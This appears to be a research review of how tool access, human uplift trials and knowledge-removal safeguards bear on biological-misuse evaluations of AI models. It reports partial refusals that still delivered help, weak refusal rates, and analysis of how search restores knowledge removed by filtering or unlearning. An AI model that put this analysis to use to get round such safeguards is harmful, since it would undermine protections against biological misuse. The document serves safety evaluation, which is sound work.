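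A low score with tools doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer and a browser for the test with five candidate proteins described earlier. The model succeeded on only 0.4% of the problems in four attempts. Exactly one of the five proteins was correct, so naming one at random each time would succeed at least once in four attempts about 59% of the time. The model did not know that only one was correct, and presumably often named several or none. The low score therefore partly reflects how OpenAI posed the question, and a user who knew there was one answer could probably do better.

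### Matching the test to the user

The objections are correct about only some users, so the tester has to say which user a test represents. The table gives the closest test setting for several kinds of user. In every case, the tester should measure the model's ability with refusals switched off where possible and test the safeguards separately.

| User | Likely access | Closest test setting | What the test may miss |
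|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a consumer product | The provider's own search, file reading and code | The product with its default tools | Whether the person asks useful questions and can carry out the answer |
| A person using a chatbot with search switched off | The model, plus any documents the person finds and pastes in | Document-supplied, with a closed-book run for comparison | Whether the person finds the right document |
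| A skilled user with a custom harness | API access, a choice of search tools, code and databases | The best result from several harnesses, including tools made for the task | Tools that nobody has built yet |
| An approved customer of a specialist biology model | Literature search, databases and biological design software, with fewer refusals | A full agent harness with the same software | Misuse by someone inside the customer's organisation |
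| An offline user of an open-weight model | Downloaded weights, saved documents and local code | Search in a fixed collection, plus code | Further training on specialist data |
| An expert team | All of these, plus colleagues and a laboratory | No benchmark comes close; experts can probe the model by hand | Most of what the team can already do without the model |

The offline user's score also depends on hardware, because the largest open-weight models need expensive machines. A tester might reasonably use a smaller model to represent one person with a laptop and the largest one to represent a well-funded group.

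Averaging scores across these settings makes little sense. Suppose a model scores 30% closed-book, 45% as a consumer product and 70% in the best custom harness. The average is about 48%, which doesn't match the performance a user would get in any of the three settings. A developer choosing safeguards for all users should use the 70% score. A developer estimating how many people could misuse the model should consider each score separately, because far more people can use the consumer product than can build the custom harness.

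### Which OpenAI tests used tools

It is often hard to tell which setting a developer used. The table shows the tool access that OpenAI mentions in its written descriptions of four biology tests. It covers the two 2025 cards above and two OpenAI cards from 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*. A dash means the card does not include the test.

| Test | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 |
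|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Browsing | Browsing for at least one model, with blocked sites | Not stated | Not stated |
| Private questions on tacit knowledge | With and without browsing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | – | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Protein binding | – | – | Computer and browser | Computer and browser |

The ChatGPT agent card gives the most detail. OpenAI also used browsing for a set of long questions on sensitive biology and for its virology troubleshooting questions, where the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it limited leakage on ProtocolQA by blocking a list of websites, using a classifier to flag runs that looked like cheating, and having people review every flagged run.

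By 2026, these explanations had mostly disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes seven of its own biology tests and mentions a computer and browser for only one. Near the start, it states that it ran its evaluations "in an offline setting" unless noted otherwise. "Offline" probably has the same meaning as in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI explained that an offline evaluation uses a fixed set of messages rather than live user traffic, so the model may still have had internet access.

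GPT-5.5 and the other models scored below the experts on the open-ended ProtocolQA, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models had browsing. If they did, it is moderately reassuring. If they did not, their scores might be a few points higher in ChatGPT, where search is available, or higher still if newer models gain more from search than the models in the earlier comparisons did.

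The omission matters more for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. OpenAI designed it to support literature retrieval, data analysis, and the use of specialist tools and databases, and offers it only to approved organisations, which would use it with tools. OpenAI's risk assessment does not mention tools in its descriptions of five of the six biology tests. The description of Labwork Bench, a private test based on real laboratory protocols, does not mention them either. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI treated both models as High in biology, so the missing information probably would not have changed its decision about safeguards, but it would matter more for a model close to the threshold.

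Other developers have left out details too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports against STREAM, a list of what a good report on a chemical or biological test should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and the one on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The criteria cover much more than tool access, and these reports are more than a year old. The study also found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark in different ways, so two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

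### SecureBio's tests before release

SecureBio comes closer to testing each model in several settings. It tested ChatGPT agent by hand as a finished product. It tested GPT-5 through the API, running each test ten times, and included a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals. That version was necessary for the agent tests because the ordinary one refused every prompt.

For GPT-5.5, SecureBio used both knowledge tests and agent tests, with OpenAI's biological content filters off.

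| Test | What it covers | Tools SecureBio lists |
|---|---|---|
| Four knowledge tests | Practical virology, molecular biology, work with human pathogens, and rare specialist knowledge | None |
| ABC-Bench | The three design and automation tasks described earlier | Python, a command line and software for each task |
| ABLE | Nine steps of a protein-design project, from planning to choosing the best candidates | Web search in every step, with Python, a command line and design software where needed |

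ABLE resembles real use more closely than the knowledge tests do, but GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from it. Some runs were also hard to classify because the model said it could not help, suggested a safer alternative, and then did work that met part of the original request. In one of the nine tasks, it made a refusal statement in every run and still scored points. Neither the refusal count nor the score is enough on its own to measure both how often the model tries to decline and how much help a user still gets.

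ABC-Bench showed a different weakness. SecureBio judged the model's biological reasoning strong, but the model sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. A skilled user would fix this in seconds, whereas a novice might paste the error message back and wait for another attempt, but the benchmark score doesn't account for this difference.

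SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes one of the few comparisons with and without a harness. On World-Class Biology, one of SecureBio's knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% inside Codex and about 68% without it. This suggests that the harness matters little for questions that mostly need specialist knowledge, at least for this model. Codex is mainly a tool for writing software, so a harness built around literature search could still make a difference.

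Scores can also change between assessments. The report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. In April, SecureBio had measured 53.2% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have changed the setup.

SecureBio learned more about what tools add from agent tests. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol read scientific papers about AI tools for biology and rebuilt the tools from the descriptions. On average, its versions reached 82% of the originals' published performance. A closed-book test couldn't have measured this ability, because it depends on reading a paper, writing code and checking that the code runs. The result also suggests that a user isn't limited to the tools that already exist.

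SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards separately, after the model's limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry.

### Browsing in LifeSciBench and the industry's guidance

In *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's benchmark of usefulness to scientists, Liu, Ho and colleagues let models browse the internet without restriction. The 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists, cover work such as designing protocols, troubleshooting and interpreting data. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, where a pass means at least 70% of the points on the task's rubric.

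Unrestricted browsing is realistic for a working scientist, and it would be odd to give a model less help in a test of danger than in a test of usefulness. But LifeSciBench ran every model with browsing, so its results don't measure how much browsing helped. The other tools differed between models because each model received files through its own interface. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of tasks with files or links. The gap may come partly from how well the interface handled the files and partly from those tasks being harder.

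LifeSciBench is also unrealistic because the model gets only one turn, so it can't ask a question or receive a correction. The researchers acknowledge that real use almost always takes several turns. A person misusing a model could also reply to it, so a single-turn test could understate how much help they would get, even if the test allows full web access.

Published industry guidance supports, in general terms, matching the test to the expected use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers choose their methods based partly on where they expect to deploy the model, along with their resources and the abilities they expect to find. Of the methods the Forum describes, a threat simulation is the closest to real misuse. Novices attempt a safe imitation of a harmful project, some with the model and some without. This tests people using the model,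 but it costs much more than a benchmark.

In its 2026 brief, the Forum recommends testing AI systems and biological software in combination, because together they may have abilities that neither has alone. It also recommends testing whether a model can use tools independently, carry out work in many steps, and rebuild restricted software from public papers. SecureBio's reproduction test on GPT-5.6 Sol is one way to test the last of these. The brief distinguishes expert from non-expert users but doesn't say which tools a tester should give the model to represent each.

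The Forum also recommends that developers monitor agents differently from chatbots. In a chat, a dangerous request usually shows in one message and its reply, but an agent's warning signs may be spread over searches, programs and downloaded data that each look ordinary. A developer that tests its model only closed-book produces no records of this activity, so it can't use those tests to check whether its monitoring would detect the signs.

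## What a model adds for a person who can already search

A person who asks a model for help usually has a search engine too, so her uplift is how much the model helps beyond what she could do with search alone. The tool gap is the difference between one model's performance with and without tools, with no user involved. The two are easy to confuse because both involve search, but either can be large while the other is small.

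The word "uplift" can hide differences between studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for studies because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of the effect. A claim of uplift is clear only if it specifies who the participants were, what they could use without the model, and which tools the model had.

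### A large tool gap with a small uplift, and the reverse

The scores in this table are invented. They are for a novice doing two routine jobs, first with only a search engine and then with a tool-enabled model as well.

| Job | Model without tools | Model with tools | Tool gap | Novice with search | Novice with search and the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an enzyme's settings in its manual | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 76% | 79% | 3 points |
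| Working out why a PCR failed | 64% | 68% | 4 points | 20% | 56% | 36 points |

Search greatly improves the model's score on enzyme settings because the manual contains the answer. But the novice can find the same manual by searching for the product's name, so the model adds little for her. With the failed PCR, she doesn't know what to search for. The model learned the usual causes in training, so it helps her a great deal, even though its own search tool adds almost nothing to its score.

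These uplift figures come from a simple formula. Let s be the novice's score with search alone, m the model's score, and u the share of questions on which she adopts the model's answer instead of her own. Her score with the model is then u × m + (1 − u) × s, so

uplift = u × (m − s)

With u at 0.75, the novice diagnoses 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 20 = 56% of the failures correctly. The uplift depends on how much more accurate the model is than the person, not on whether its answers come from memory or search. An expert who could diagnose 65% of the failures with search alone would gain only about 2 points from the same model. Real users don't choose at random, so someone who can recognise a bad answer will do better than the formula predicts, and someone who is most easily persuaded when the model is wrong will do worse.

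### The argument that people can search anyway

Some people argue that search-enabled models add little risk because a person could use the same search engine to find whatever the model finds on the web. On this view, a model that scores well because it can search gives that person nothing new.

Being able to search makes a model redundant only if finding the text is the hard part. Suppose a novice's gel shows extra bands because she used the annealing temperature for Taq with a high-fidelity enzyme. She could find the enzyme's manual with one search, but she first has to suspect the temperature. Then she has to find the right row in it and apply it to her own primers. A model could suggest the temperature as the cause from her description of the gel, even without search.

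In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) also worry that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. The person in their example could already find the information.

The argument also assumes that people search about as well as models do. People sometimes search better. In *The Synthetic Web*, false articles misled GPT-5 far more than they misled people. But those articles were about invented events, which anyone can follow. A novice who opens a specialist paper may not understand it well enough to tell whether it is the right one.

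### The 2024 studies

Two early studies seemed to support the argument. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks about biological threats. Half of each group used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. RAND, a US research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64).

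In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI also saw from participants' searches that published protocols were easier to find than it had expected.

OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis for security reasons, so the study measured what a model without tools adds to search. It can't show that a model with search adds little, and OpenAI listed the missing tools as a limitation. The experts also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may be why they gained more than the students. Both studies used models from 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

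### Novices answering questions at a desk

Newer models produced much larger gains on written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English, film and psychology, and answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single long task, either with or without models.

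In the search-only condition, people could use the web but no language models, and they had to avoid Google's AI summaries. In the assisted condition, they could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The assisted group could apparently also search the internet. After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked them where the models had been so unhelpful that they had to search online instead. One participant wrote that Claude and Gemini had given conflicting answers about whether water would work in a procedure, and that settling the question required outside research.

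The assisted group also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. They could send it one request an hour and used it on 37.5% of their tasks. It is the only model the participants used that Zhang and colleagues describe as having internet access. The assisted condition therefore mixed models with and without search, so the results can't show how much the models' search contributed.

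The table gives the average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Search only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points |
| Designing DNA fragments, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points |
| A long virology design task, with the source paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

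The search-only scores on the two question sets are very low. Each question asks a person to pick out every correct statement from a list, and guessing on a list of four would succeed one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. On virology troubleshooting, novices who could search for up to an hour and a half did at most slightly better than guessing. One of them wrote that, without any background knowledge, all they could do was start sifting through papers.

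After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain is large, but most answers were wrong in both conditions.

### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

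Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on questions about molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts could search the web but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had up to 90. With the same time limit, the experts might have won more of these comparisons. The comparison between the two novice conditions is fairer because both had the same time limit.

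Models alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology questions, the best score for a model alone was 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

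Zhang and colleagues tested the standalone models on these questions with a single prompt and do not mention any tools. If the models had none, much of what they could offer the novices came from training, as in the example of the failed PCR. The tool gap measured on these questions might have been close to zero, even though the uplift was large.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad and difficult academic test, people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. People and models may work well together on open-ended questions, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but leakage through people's own searches may also have raised their score. A few participants found full questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

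The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered all the questions from the six benchmarks, so one or two unusually good or bad users could have affected the results. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and people without models may have tried less hard.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of them may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, so this is weaker evidence than if they had all said it was easy.

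### Is finding the text the hard part?

The virology design task tests the unstated premise most directly, because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the paper on which the task was based. Participants without models did about as well as those with them. Zhang and colleagues think that, because they supplied the paper, participants only had to read it and didn't have to search the literature.

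This result supports the premise that finding the text is the hard part, but the argument still fails because people with the same search engine did not get the same results in the other tests. If finding the text was also the hard part of those tests, people with only a search engine were evidently bad at it, and the models helped by finding or remembering what people could not. Otherwise, the models helped with something else.

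The evidence from this one task is also thin. Only about 15 people took part. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. They also refused some requests, and the instructions for people left out a required part of the last question. The assisted group may have gained nothing because the models were less useful than usual, rather than because people with the paper needed no help.

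The task of designing DNA fragments is clearer evidence against the premise. No web page contains the answer for a new sequence, so a novice has to understand the method and write a program that applies it. A novice can learn to do both by searching, but slowly. On another ABC-Bench task, a participant without models watched a whole video course to understand a standard program for comparing sequences, and thought asking a model one question would have been quicker.

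Zhang and colleagues also had a language model classify the participants' written notes. Signs that someone had corrected a major error were 37 percentage points more common with models, although the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67. Independent research showed no clear change. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help (35%), followed by finding information (25%). So finding information was part of the benefit, but probably not most of it.

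### Novices working in a laboratory

Written answers are only part of an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-six had access to the internet alone, and 77 also had access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

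The participants had five tasks, which together imitated a longer virology procedure but used harmless materials. They had to measure small volumes with a pipette, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measure an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues told them the goals but gave them no protocols. The participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

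The primary endpoint (the main outcome, chosen in advance) was completing the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

This difference measures what a model adds to internet access, because the internet-only group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. A model that only repeated what is on those sites would show no uplift, even if it were useful to someone with no internet. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

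The trial had only one kind of model access, so it can't separate the effect of the models themselves from the effect of their tools.

### What the laboratory result can rule out

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its primary result is imprecise. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

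The researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that someone with AI models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit and even some harm. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The result still makes a very large average benefit from these AI models unlikely.

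The group with models also made more partial progress, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Joining pieces of DNA went less well. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they got the materials right no faster than the others, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Code and dedicated sequence tools help with these mistakes, which a novice with a search engine can't easily correct, so better tools might have produced more uplift here.

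Both the group with models and the internet-only group named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to describe in words. People with models made fewer web searches than the internet-only group, so the models partly replaced searching. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check for a link.

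The models are also old. The trial began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. Newer models might help more with DNA design and with interpreting photographs of a failed experiment, but a person would still have to do the lab work by hand.

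### Why help on paper may not reach the bench

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, interprets them as evidence that the knowledge barriers in biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That is reasonable, but the trials also differed in how much help novices got. Zhang and colleagues gave people questions written by experts, with the right technical terms, which a novice could pass on to a model. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong and describe it without knowing those terms. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices.

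A large improvement in planning can barely show up in a small laboratory trial. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and enough manual skill to succeed, and only 10% of novices have that skill. If a model raises the share with a sound plan from 20% to 60%, and planning and manual skill are independent, overall success rises from 2% to 6%. A trial would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this tripling.

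The physical barrier matters less if someone else does the lab work. The commentary points to a case neither trial covered, in which a novice plans an experiment with a model and trained staff or robots carry it out in a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers. In the example above, if the laboratory never made a mistake, success would rise from 20% to 60%, and about 25 people per group would be enough to detect the change.

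### A trial with three groups

To separate uplift from the effect of the model's tools, a trial needs three groups of similar people, assigned at random:

- People with a search engine and no model.
- People with a search engine and a model that has no tools.
- People with a search engine and the same model with search, code and databases.

All three groups should have the same tasks, time limit and training. The researchers should also run the model by itself on the same tasks, with and without tools. They could then compare the tool gap with the uplift to see how much of the tool gap shows up in users' results.

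If people in both model groups adopt 75% of the model's answers, the formula from the start of this section predicts quite different results for the two invented jobs.

| Job | Search alone | Search and a model without tools | Search and a model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an enzyme's settings | 76% | 42% | 79% |
| Working out why a PCR failed | 20% | 53% | 56% |

A model without tools would greatly lower people's scores on the enzyme settings if they trusted its faulty memory instead of opening the manual. If they checked the manual anyway, their score would stay near 76%. They could also find the manual themselves and paste it into the chat, so the model wouldn't need to search for it. Because people can do either, the model's tools may add less to a person's score than to the model's own. Only a trial would show how often people check the manual.

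Measuring the effect of the tools could require many participants. In the example of the failed PCR, about 25 people per group would be enough to detect the difference between 20% and 56%. Detecting the 3-point difference between the two model groups would take about 4,300 people per group if each answered one question. Far fewer would be needed if each person answered many questions under all three conditions in random order. A study could sensibly start with written tasks on harmless protocols and move to the laboratory only if the tools made a clear difference on those tasks.

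No published trial seems to have included all three groups, though a developer may have run one privately. OpenAI's 2024 study compared people using search alone with people using search and a model without tools. Zhang and colleagues compared people using search alone with people using a mixture of models, some of which could search. Subtracting one study's result from the other's would not isolate the effect of tools, because the models, people and tasks all differed.

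Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, used three groups, but for another purpose. One group planned with only a search engine, one used a model from the start, and one planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. They confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four areas they studied, radiological threats. They did not compare a model with tools to the same model without them. No group revised its plan with search alone, so some of the third group's improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

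*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study from another field, compared a group that had ChatGPT but no search engine with a group that had Google with its AI features switched off. This tests a model as a replacement for search, but someone planning an experiment would normally have both a model and search.

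## What the gap means for safeguards that remove knowledge

A developer can try to limit uplift by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. But if the model can use tools to find the missing text and can interpret it, removing the knowledge may lower its closed-book score without much reducing the help a user gets.

### How the three methods work

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts safeguards for open-weight models by whether they restrict access to a capability, remove it after training, or prevent it from developing.

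Filtering the training data is the most common way to prevent a capability. To make a model that knew nothing about PCR, for example, a developer would remove the papers, manuals and forum posts on the subject and train on everything else. The model could then only guess at an annealing temperature. But given the enzyme's manual, it could probably find the right number, because it would have learned to read tables from millions of other documents. Filtering should therefore lower closed-book scores much more than scores with documents supplied.

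Unlearning starts from a finished model. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Many unlearning methods raise the loss on chosen texts and try to keep it low on others. In simplified form, they minimise

L = −λ₁ × L_forget + λ₂ × L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the texts to forget, L_retain is the loss on the texts to keep, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. This formula doesn't determine what happens when someone supplies the forgotten text. The model may have lost only its ability to recall the answer, or it may now handle any text on the topic badly.

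Circuit breaking also happens after training, and it acts on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The developer trains small additions to several layers of the model. These should leave the activations unchanged for harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction for text on the chosen topic, which disrupts the processing. A supplied passage on that topic goes through the same layers, so circuit breaking should lower both scores.

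| Method | Expected closed-book score on the topic | Expected document-supplied score on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Low | High, if general reading skill is enough |
| Unlearning | Low, at least on direct questions | Depends on the method |
| Circuit breaking | Low | Low |

### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two of these predictions in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material.

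The full filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks whether each of the others is about the unwanted topics. The classifier is much slower than the term check, but it processes few documents, so running it took less than 1% as much computation as training.

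O'Brien and colleagues did not always use both filtering stages. The word list alone flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in the final part. One filtered model was trained without any of the flagged documents. Another had the same main training data, but the classifier checked the flagged documents in the final part and kept nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of the documents in that part were removed. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

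The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options. They also ran a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent net loss on subjects outside biology.

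The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed topics during further training on text about them. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as in models with the post-training safeguards. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information alone explains it.

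### With and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues wrote another test to see whether the filtered models could use knowledge they lacked when the prompt supplied it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions closed-book and then with the abstract in the prompt.

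Filtered models lacked the knowledge when tested closed-book, but like the unfiltered model, they answered well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the text they were given contained the answer. Both results match the predictions and suggest that the methods complement each other, since filtering is more durable and circuit breaking also impairs the use of supplied text. However, none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

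The abstracts came from the same collection as the papers used to make the word list, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. It might remove less of the knowledge needed to answer questions from other sources.

### What this means for protocol planning

The test shows that a filtered model can read an answer, which is much easier than planning a protocol. The researchers supplied the right passage every time. With a search tool, the model has to find the passage itself, and without training on the subject it may not search for the right thing. For instance, a model that was never trained on text about PCR enzymes is unlikely to look up whether replacing Taq will affect a later cloning step, although the explanation is easy to find.

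A protocol also needs many facts. If it needs five separate facts and the model has an 80% chance of finding and reading each one correctly, the model gets all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Abstracts seldom contain the quantities and settings a protocol needs, and models are still poor at getting exact records from databases. A multiple-choice question about one abstract involves none of these difficulties.

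The models were also small and had no training to follow instructions or use tools. A larger model is better at searching, reading several papers and filling in what they omit, so tools might restore more of its ability. *Deep Ignorance* may therefore overstate the protection filtering gives, while its other limits may lead it to understate that protection. We can't infer from its results how well filtering would protect against a capable agent that plans protocols.

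### Measuring how much protection survives

A developer can answer this question by testing two versions of the same model, one intact and one filtered, each with and without tools. The surviving protection is

S = (intact score with tools − filtered score with tools) / (intact score closed-book − filtered score closed-book)

If S is 1, filtering lowers the score by as many points with tools as without them. If S is 0, the filtered model does as well as the intact one when both have tools. The same formula works for unlearning and circuit breaking.

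The scores below are invented. In both jobs, filtering costs the model 40 points closed-book.

| Job | Intact, closed-book | Filtered, closed-book | Intact, with search | Filtered, with search | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an enzyme's settings | 70% | 30% | 88% | 84% | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| Explaining why an unusual PCR failed | 60% | 20% | 66% | 34% | 32/40 = 0.8 |

Search restores nearly everything the filtered model is missing for the first job, because the manual is easy to find and contains the answer. Few pages describe the problem in the failed PCR, so the intact model relies on what it learned from many scattered papers, and the filtered model can't easily replace that knowledge.

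These scores come from the earlier formula for search. Suppose both models find the right source with probability r, answer with the same accuracy a when they do, and fall back on memory when they don't. Then

intact score with search = r × a + (1 − r) × intact closed-book score

filtered score with search = r × a + (1 − r) × filtered closed-book score

The r × a terms cancel when we subtract, and S = 1 − r, so protection survives to the extent that search fails. In the table, a is 0.9 for both jobs, while r is 0.9 for the enzyme settings and 0.2 for the failed PCR.

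Real models won't fit this formula exactly. If the filtered model writes worse queries or understands less of what it finds, S will be higher than 1 − r. The formula also assumes that a failed search does no harm, which isn't always true.

S equals 1 minus the difference between the filtered and intact models' tool gaps, divided by the number of points that filtering takes off the closed-book score. In the enzyme settings, search adds 54 points to the filtered model's score and 18 to the intact model's. The 36-point difference cancels 90% of the 40-point protection, so S is 0.1.

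A filtered model can be unsafe even when S is high. If tools raise the intact model from 60% to 95% and the filtered one from 20% to 55%, S is 1, but the filtered model with tools is nearly as capable as the intact one was without them. A developer that would act when a model scores 50% should be concerned despite the perfect ratio. It should therefore publish all four scores along with S.

S can also be low for reasons unrelated to recovered knowledge. If the tasks are easy, both models may score close to 100% with tools, leaving little room for a difference. S also falls toward zero if both models find the answer key online, even when neither could do the task unaided. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that simple questions overstate how much knowledge unlearning has removed. A test made only of such questions would exaggerate the closed-book difference and could make S look too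 low.

The measure also needs a lot of tasks. With 125 tasks, the size of ProtocolQA2, and four independent scores, the estimate of 0.8 for the failed PCR would have a standard error of about 0.19 and a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. A ratio based on a small closed-book difference would be even less certain.

### Unlearned models with search tools

The closest published results that allow this calculation are about people and books, not protocols. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four methods to make small open models forget facts about famous people, and one of those methods on facts from the *Harry Potter* books. They then tested the intact and unlearned models, both alone and as agents with external tools.

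The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column can be calculated from the other four.

| Facts, model and unlearning method | Intact, alone | Unlearned, alone | Intact, with tools | Unlearned, with tools | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Qwen-3-4B, negative preference optimization | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 0.46 |
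| People, Qwen-3-4B, rejection tuning | 57.7 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 0.48 |
| People, Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 57.7 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 1.13 |
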